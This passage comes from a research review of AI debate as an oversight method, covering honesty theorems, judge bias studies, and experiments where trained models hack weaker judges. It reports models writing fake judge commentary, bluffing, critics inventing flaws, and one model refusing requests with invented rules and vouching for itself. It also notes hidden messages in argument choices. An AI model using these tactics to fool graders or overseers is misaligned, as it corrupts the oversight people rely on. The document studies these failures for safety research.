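so the judge needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to expose it. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Each debate uses one human judgment. Checking every final claim would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion, if each claim had 99 subclaims.

An honest prover with arguments of this kind wins whatever the opponent does. A dishonest prover always runs some risk of losing, so honesty is the better choice on each question. Honesty is also the opponent's best choice whatever the prover does (a *dominant strategy*). This guarantee is much stronger than the one in prover-estimator debate, which holds on average, and it applies even if the prover knows far more than the opponent. The opponent has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion but doesn't need to know which of them are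 false.

Li and colleagues' proof that fragile arguments take many human judgments to check also shows that no protocol can do much better than random sampling if it can only ask the oracle for answers. Suppose two oracles differ only on one hidden block, and the conclusion is true under the first and false under the second. A judge who never asks about that block can't tell the oracles apart. If every part of an argument with *d* rounds has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is some block that *m* questions reach with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, being right 90% of the time again takes at least 820 human judgments. Random sampling needs about 2,400, which is within a factor of three of the best possible.

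To go further, a protocol would have to use more than answers from a black box. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether a milder assumption about it would help. They also ask whether a protocol could make more use of the opponent's knowledge, since the opponent in their protocol only samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims, which are usually delicate, in a language a computer can check, and debate only the claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

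The opponent does little here, and *How to Avoid Debate* shows that under similar conditions a single expert is enough. Suppose a conclusion stays the same even if up to 1% of the human answers behind it change. The expert supplies all the questions and answers that its argument relies on. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error, and if fewer are wrong, the conclusion stands anyway. The expert also has to prove that it asked the right questions. This is harder when some questions depend on earlier answers, so the expert must first commit to a short checksum of the whole list of questions and answers. Unlike the protocol of Li and colleagues, this one requires everyone to fix the complete computation in advance, so the expert can't develop its argument as it goes.

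All these theorems concern whether the answer is right. Holland and colleagues point out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private. A prover with many valid ways to break down a claim could also hide a message in its choice among them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### An attempt to train the equilibrium

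In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator assigned them probabilities, and the prover chose which one to pursue. Instead of human judges, two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote.

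Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration to reduce its error under the quadratic score. They updated the prover in every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This schedule followed the theorem's leader-follower structure.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's error varied a little less than it did without training but did not fall steadily, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to run 120 iterations.

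In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's first subclaim did not capture the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator's figures were near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage. A constant estimate of 50% gives the judge no information. A competent prover could easily have exploited this by leading the debate to a claim it could identify as true or false, but this prover did not.

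Guan and Hou conclude in their abstract that the models settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving no information. Their results better support the second, since the prover barely changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. They also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, but list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was invented to address.

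They say, correctly, that their results don't refute the theory. The theorem describes what happens if the estimator responds well to the prover and the prover has stable arguments whose subclaims it can judge. Their models met neither condition. The training also differed from the game in the theorem, because the estimator learned to match the stronger models' labels rather than to minimise the prover's payoff. Failure to reach an equilibrium under these conditions is weak evidence about whether honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium.

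But a proof about equilibrium is useful for safety only if training can reach that equilibrium, and the experiment shows that setting the right rewards isn't enough. Guan and Hou propose reaching it in stages. They would first ensure that the final judgments are consistent and that the prover's subclaims follow from its claims. Next they would train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then train both models together, and only then add hidden flaws.

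Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train than a leader-follower equilibrium. In their protocol, the opponent can follow a fixed sampling rule, so only the prover has to learn. But the prover may still have little incentive to learn, because with a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, a lie might make it lose only one debate in 1,024.

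## What if the judge errs in predictable ways?

All of these protocols end with a human judgment, and most of the theorems assume that this judgment is correct. In their safety case sketch, UK AISI call this the assumption of "good human input," which requires people, or models that simulate them, to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. They limit the sketch to questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias there.

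### Errors that repetition makes worse

If judges err at random, a majority vote helps. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 75% of the time. But if a question misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. Adding more judges lowers this further.

A dishonest expert will look for such questions. Suppose judges are right 82% of the time overall but wrong 90% of the time on one kind of question. An expert who can steer every debate to that kind of question wins 90% of the time against one judge and almost always against eleven. Recursion can make this easier, because in many protocols a debater helps choose which subclaim the judge sees.

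### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In May 2025, Irving proposed a partial defence for developers who believe that people make few errors but don't know where those errors are. One debater, the advocate, argues that a claim is true, and the opponent tries to show that it is false. The opponent chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, the opponent may replace the judge's answer with any other. The rule can mark only a small fraction ε of questions:

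Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ

Suppose a debate is about whether most of 99 papers support a drug. The debate can put 1,000 equally likely questions to the judge, including one about each paper. If ε is 1%, the opponent can rewrite up to ten answers. If only 45 papers support the drug but the judge wrongly counts eight more, the 53 look like a majority. An opponent who knows about the eight errors can correct them and win. If 66 papers support the drug and the judge counts them correctly, the opponent can remove at most ten, so the claim survives with 56.

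If the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, the opponent can correct every error, so a false claim can't win by exploiting them. But a true claim with narrow support can lose. If 55 papers support the drug, the opponent can reduce the count to 45 with ten rewrites, and an honest advocate loses. The judge's own errors may also count against the advocate, so to be sure of winning, the advocate's argument has to withstand errors on up to 2ε of the questions.

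The rule *R* is usually too large to write down, so Irving borrowed the idea behind cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of the opponent at the start and asks it afresh whether it rejects each given question. A random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. But the copy has to know in advance where the judge will go wrong, which could be very hard. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Realistic opponents could correct only errors that a reasonably simple rule can pick out.

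The proposal also requires developers to choose μ, and the obvious choices cause problems. One is the range of questions that people normally answer, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If 80% of their questions fall within the 1% that people get wrong, the judge will be wrong 80% of the time. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that the opponent may be able to rewrite everything relevant to the dispute. If only fifty of a million ordinary questions bear on a drug's safety, an ε of 1% allows 10,000 rewrites, enough to cover all fifty.

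The other choice is the set of questions that trained debaters reach. Developers can observe these, but they still have to find out how often people answer them wrongly. In another comment, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This second method finds roughly the largest ε that still allows progress, which may not be enough to protect against the judge's errors.

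### Measuring discrimination and confidence separately

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that researchers have studied the properties of these judgments remarkably little. One proposal is to measure them with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

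The judge would rate the truth of each subclaim in a debate and give a confidence, before choosing a winner. The *hit rate* is the share of true subclaims that the judge accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of false ones. Discrimination is then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of zero means that the judge can't tell true from false.

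Suppose one judge accepts 84% of true subclaims and 16% of false ones, and another accepts 98% and 52%. Both have a *d*′ of about 2, so they discriminate equally well, but the second is more lenient. A dishonest expert would prefer the second judge, but that judge could remove the advantage just by demanding more before accepting a subclaim. A judge with a low *d*′ needs better evidence or more skill instead.

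A second measure, *meta-d*′, captures how well the judge's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing it by *d*′ gives a ratio that is 1 for an ideal judge, and the proposal treats a ratio below 0.5 as poor. This ratio differs from calibration, because a judge who is 95% confident when right and 85% confident when wrong separates the two well but is still badly overconfident.

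The proposal also adds a model that flags subclaims likely to exploit known biases, so that the protocol can withhold them or attach a warning. Its author was unsure whether a model could detect subtle manipulation in free-form arguments, and nobody has reported testing the full scheme. The measurements alone would be useful if researchers took them separately for different kinds of claim, because an overall *d*′ of 2 offers little protection against an expert who can find a kind of claim for which *d*′ is negative.

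### Judges who hear only one side

*Confirmation bias* shows how people can go wrong even when they try to check an answer. In the study, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research guidelines from GPT-4.

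GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without guidelines were right 74% of the time and those with guidelines 73%, so neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the research made participants more confident in the wrong answer. Many explained they had found nothing to contradict it. The guidelines didn't help much because, by experts' estimates, only 39% of the questions they suggested were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

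Hearing a second side is not enough if that side doesn't really argue. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. One copy of a model neutrally explained the true answer, for example that sharks can get cancer. A second copy defended a false answer confidently and emotionally, and a third chose between them and rated its own confidence. Neither side could reply to the other. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited the answers to lengths from 30 to 300 words.

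They measured how often the judge chose the falsehood, and also weighted each choice by the judge's confidence *c*:

weighted override rate = (sum of *c* over wrong choices) / (sum of *c* over all choices)

If a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, its error rate is 30%, or 39% when weighted by confidence. Most of the models had their lowest weighted error rates when answers were limited to 90–120 words. Phi-4, one of the largest, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong.

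This experiment shows that a confident style can mislead small models. It is weaker evidence about debate, because the rules barred the honest side from arguing persuasively or pointing out the other's error. It also had no comparison in which both sides used the same style.

### Does debate correct people's beliefs?

When a biased judge hears a real debate, the opponent may supply evidence that the judge would otherwise have missed. But the judge may instead pick out whatever supports its existing belief, in which case a longer transcript just gives it more to pick from.

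*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after talking with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the models could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

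| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges, but the difference for the sceptical judges could have been due to chance.

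Most of that advantage came from protecting judges who were already right. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13% of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting confident mistakes. After a debate, 33% of these judges' wrong answers became right, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though this difference was not significant. An opponent therefore seems more reliable at stopping a liar from misleading judges who are right than at correcting judges who are confidently wrong.

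The judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but it was still not very informative. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Their human experiments involved 507 judges, roughly half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, and neither had a source hidden from the judge.

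The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but barely changed with a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group had only about 90 people and happened to start below chance. Even if the debates had just confused everyone into guessing, its accuracy would have risen to 50%, so up to nine of the 16 points may not reflect better judgment. The consultancy group started just above 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

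Confidence was more useful here. Across the debate and deliberation groups, 61% of judgments made after the debate were right, rising to 74% among judges who were at least 75% confident. A decision rule could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts, but this would leave many questions undecided.

### Why model judges differ

Carro and colleagues found examples of both correction and entrenchment in model judges. They instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its initial belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved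 from 4% to 20% after debate when it started with a false belief.

These figures may partly reflect how each model resolves conflicting instructions. But results were mixed even without an assigned belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. They also suspect that it works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, though they did not vary this gap directly. Human judges did benefit, even though they were probably much further behind the debaters.

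*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more specific about what the judge needs. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of that model acted as a critic free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In one pairing, a judge that always agreed with the proposer would have been right 61% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

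The table shows how much the critic improved this score, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | logic | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | logic | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
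| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Because the two conditions either both held or both failed, these five pairings can't show which one matters more. The gain also depends on the prompt, as a simpler one halved the first figure to 7.3.

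In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In signal detection terms, the critic improved their discrimination and did not just make them stricter. All of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, found that a rebuttal could help a weakened judge. When the first debater could answer its critic, this judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without the rebuttal.

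Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found gains from debate in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. Some of these gains came from undoing the harm of one-sided advocacy. On mathematics, gpt-oss judges scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with full consultancy, but 0.750 when they saw only the proposed solution with no argument for it.

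The judges also depended heavily on the critic being right. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the questions that mislead the critic are harder. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping," despite instructions to check for itself. This is worrying because a judge who defers to a better-informed critic will also defer to a dishonest one.

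A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader," not an opponent in a debate, and that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultants make judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point, but showed that the gains remained under measures that correct for this tendency. One such measure averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, and it rose by 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. The experiments therefore give good evidence that an honest, capable critic can help a judge who checks its claims, but they don't test a critic who wants to mislead.

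Debate is more likely to correct the judge when it brings in facts that the judge lacks but can check, as with the sources in the COVID-19 debates or a test case that breaks a program. Bias has more influence when the judge already has a firm view, can't check the arguments, or follows whichever debater it trusts more.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can protect against one judge's bias only if they don't all share it. Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of models, after other researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder.

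Voting worked best for human judges. When their individual answers were grouped and each vote was weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after reading a debate did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The model panels had three or seven members, and the researchers gave the majority a true belief in half the panels and a false one in the other half. A vote that reproduced these beliefs would be right 50% of the time. Voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.8% of the time, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. Requiring the copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell even in panels where most members started with the true belief, from 93% to 82%.

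In the discussions, being in the majority helped a belief prevail more than being true did. In panels of three copies of one model that did not have to agree, lone judges with the true belief gave it up 26% of the time, while lone judges with the false belief switched to the true one 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models and invented personal backgrounds, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because the researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, they can't tell which helped. They also did not test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked best for people.

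The debaters in all these panels defended statements the researchers had written in advance. No panel faced an expert who had searched for a claim that most of its members would misjudge.

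## What happens when models are trained to win over a fixed judge?

Reinforcement learning carries out that kind of search without anyone planning it. The model in training writes several answers to each question, and a judge scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. If something in an answer sways the judge for a bad reason, the algorithm reinforces that too, because it uses only the score.

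A rare exploit can spread quickly during training. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a confident phrase that raises the chance of acceptance from 70% to 95%. In a simple model of training, each round makes a kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, so the odds that an answer contains the phrase grow by a factor of 95/70, or about 1.36, per round. The phrase appears in half of all answers after 23 rounds and in 90% after 30.

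Exploits also tend to work on more questions than real skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, with rewards based on an answer key, it did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. They tentatively suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while a mathematical technique helps with only some problems. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

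### A better judge can still lose

One response is to use a judge that reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. This model scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained further models to get high scores from each judge.

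Training against the judges that didn't reason led to ordinary judge hacking. The training judge's scores rose, and those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Against the judges that reasoned, both sets of scores rose, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusals with invented rules and then vouch for their own conduct. One of them, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also beat the reference model about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing judged by GPT-4.1, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. The Llama model fooled judges much stronger than itself, even though the researchers had added a rule to the judges' instructions to prevent such tricks.

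Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers gives little warning of this. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest judge that didn't reason scored 0.88 and a smaller judge that did reason scored 0.86. But of the two, only the larger judge led to severe hacking that gpt-oss-120b could detect when models were trained against it.

Earlier research had left it unclear whether an opponent would help the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made the judge four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants did not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training on human feedback had made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language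 Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading experiment in that study had cut its stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. In the one setting they re-ran, with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

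### Training with no opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test so far of whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking. They expect developers to use current models to score the training of the next generation, since many tasks have no answer key and some attempts are far too long for people to read. They therefore trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

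The tasks were competition mathematics problems. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

In the version without an opponent, the model (the *proposer*) wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share in its favour.

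To detect hacking, the researchers tracked how well the verdicts matched the correct answers, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

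Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. If the proposer then learns to be more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The proposer's reward rises from 69% to 96%, and the coefficient falls to 0.20.

Training without an opponent followed this pattern and then got worse. The reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. The proposer had learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts, declare problems flawed and include fake commentary from the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

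### Adding a critic

In the debate version, a *critic* read the solution and replied to it before the judge decided. The critic's reward was 1 minus the proposer's, so if a solution won six of the eight verdicts, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles under different instructions and was trained on both. Each side could reason privately at length, but the critic was penalized if its visible reply exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

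The judge's verdicts now stayed accurate for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | declined |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% | held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | held roughly steady |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They compared four pooled debate runs, which differed in their word limits and instructions, with three runs that had no opponent.

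The difference in peaks also understates the benefit of debate, because the researchers used the answer key to find each peak. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop, and would probably train past the peak and lose accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points.

The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. But it doesn't easily explain why accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. To see when learning stopped, the researchers had proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other. The critic stopped improving consistently about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off.

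The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way whether its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, or to present the strongest case against every solution, because its reward depended only on the verdict.

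### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

To make the judge rely more on the debate, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge's accuracy fell fastest when it heard only the proposer, more slowly when it also heard a critic, and most slowly when the proposer could reply to the critic. Letting the proposer reply made up for most of the lost accuracy, though it had made no difference in early trials with the normal judge.

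The arguments did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffing, including false statements about what the proposer had written. When the proposer got a rebuttal, it responded with emphatic formatting and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the whole exchange. Kenton and colleagues call this only a tentative sign that extra rounds help, because neither side had learned to argue the way the researchers had hoped.

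In another set of runs, the proposer was told to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak during training, with or without a critic. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. With the normal judge, debate again prevented accuracy from declining after the peak.

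With the weakened judge, they also told both sides to mislead. The proposer still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse. Training never taught the critic to stop inventing errors, because this worked. Without a critic, a proposer told to mislead hacked the weakened judge more slowly than an ordinary proposer did. The researchers suspect that it first spent about a fifth of the training learning to ignore its instructions.

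They describe this as a relatively mild test. A prompt sets a model's initial behaviour, and training can easily change that. A model that had already learned to deceive might be much harder to correct.

### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to prevent hacking without a critic. In one attempt, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it thought was better, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The model hacked this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In another attempt, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

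In preliminary runs, two variations on debate did no better than training with no opponent. One allowed draws, and the other used a critic that didn't learn. The researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The research group Arcadia Alignment found little difference between optimised and unoptimised critics when it picked the best of many sampled answers instead of training a model. When each question's answer is picked separately, a trick gains no advantage from working on every question, which may explain why a critic that keeps adapting seemed less necessary there.

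### A critic that learns to attack everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who found a more troubling combination of results. Both debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They used mathematics problems from the harder levels of a standard set of competition questions. In the shorter protocol, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. The longer one added an answer from the proposer and a second reply from the critic.

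The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate protocols produced better proposals than training with no critic did, but worse ones than training on the correct answers did. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already recognise nearly every correct solution.

In the longer protocol, however, the weak judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 steps of training, as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer protocol, it often began by agreeing with the proposer, then reversed itself in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser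 extent.

The comparison between protocols is weak evidence, because each result came from a single run and more work had gone into the debate instructions than into those for the version with no critic. The critic's behaviour is more convincing, because it appeared with both judges and follows directly from the rewards.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ partly because the other team's problems were easy. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them, and the other team limited how much it could write, which left less room to learn mathematics. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the proposer and the critic still had a lot to learn about the task itself. But the group's own early runs, which had no word limit, went wrong in the same way. The critic's replies grew longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed.

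### How proposals can improve while verdicts get worse

It may seem odd that a judge who rejects correct solutions can still train a better proposer. The reason is that the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for its good and bad solutions. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A proposer that replaces a wrong solution with a correct one raises its expected reward by

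*a* − *b*

A critic who makes the judge harsher towards all solutions may lower both *a* and *b* but leave much of this difference intact. The table gives invented examples in which 90% of the solutions are correct.

| Situation | Accepts correct solutions (*a*) | Accepts wrong solutions (*b*) | Share of verdicts that are right | Reward for being correct (*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 35% | 92% | 0.60 |
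| The critic attacks everything | 50% | 5% | 55% | 0.45 |
| The proposer has hacked the judge | 99% | 96% | 90% | 0.03 |
| The critic has hacked the judge completely | 5% | 1% | 14% | 0.04 |

In the second row, the judge is right only slightly more than half the time, but the proposer still has most of its original incentive to solve the problem. The third row is close to OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge believes every answer. The judge is right 90% of the time there only because most of the solutions are correct, and the proposer gains almost nothing by being correct.

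The last row shows why accuracy can still collapse if nothing restrains the critic. Once the judge rejects nearly every solution, the proposer has almost no incentive to favor correct ones. The runs by Wells and colleagues may have stopped well short of this point, and longer training could have reached it.

### The critic's incentives

In both studies, the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution. Suppose the judge rejects a correct solution 5% of the time when the critic says it is correct and 30% of the time when the critic invents a flaw. If each rejection earns the critic a reward of 1, inventing a flaw earns it 0.25 more on average than telling the truth. The critic then has no truthful answer that earns as much, unlike the proposer, which can always choose to defend a correct solution.

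The order of speaking adds to this advantage. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution it has seen, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. When the critic also has the last word, nobody can rebut a false accusation made in that final turn.

An obvious fix is to reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the right verdict, whether that means accepting or rejecting the solution. But this requires the correct answers, which developers lack in the cases where they most need a judge. Training is hard even with those answers. Kenton and colleagues used them to train a critic against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a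 clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree freely, but they did not train it, so they did not test whether it would still agree as readily after training with this kind of reward.

### Limiting what the critic can say

Word limits are the only fix that has worked in training so far. They kept the critic from overwhelming the judge with long replies. The debate runs behaved similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, except that at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The proposer's accuracy still remained stable at that limit.

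The limits also restrict honest criticism. A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who couldn't have found it alone. The human debaters at OpenAI had the same difficulty explaining a switch in meaning in 250 characters. Kenton and colleagues say that the limits might make the judge miss subtle flaws, and that needing them at all does not inspire confidence. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

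### Penalties and simultaneous statements

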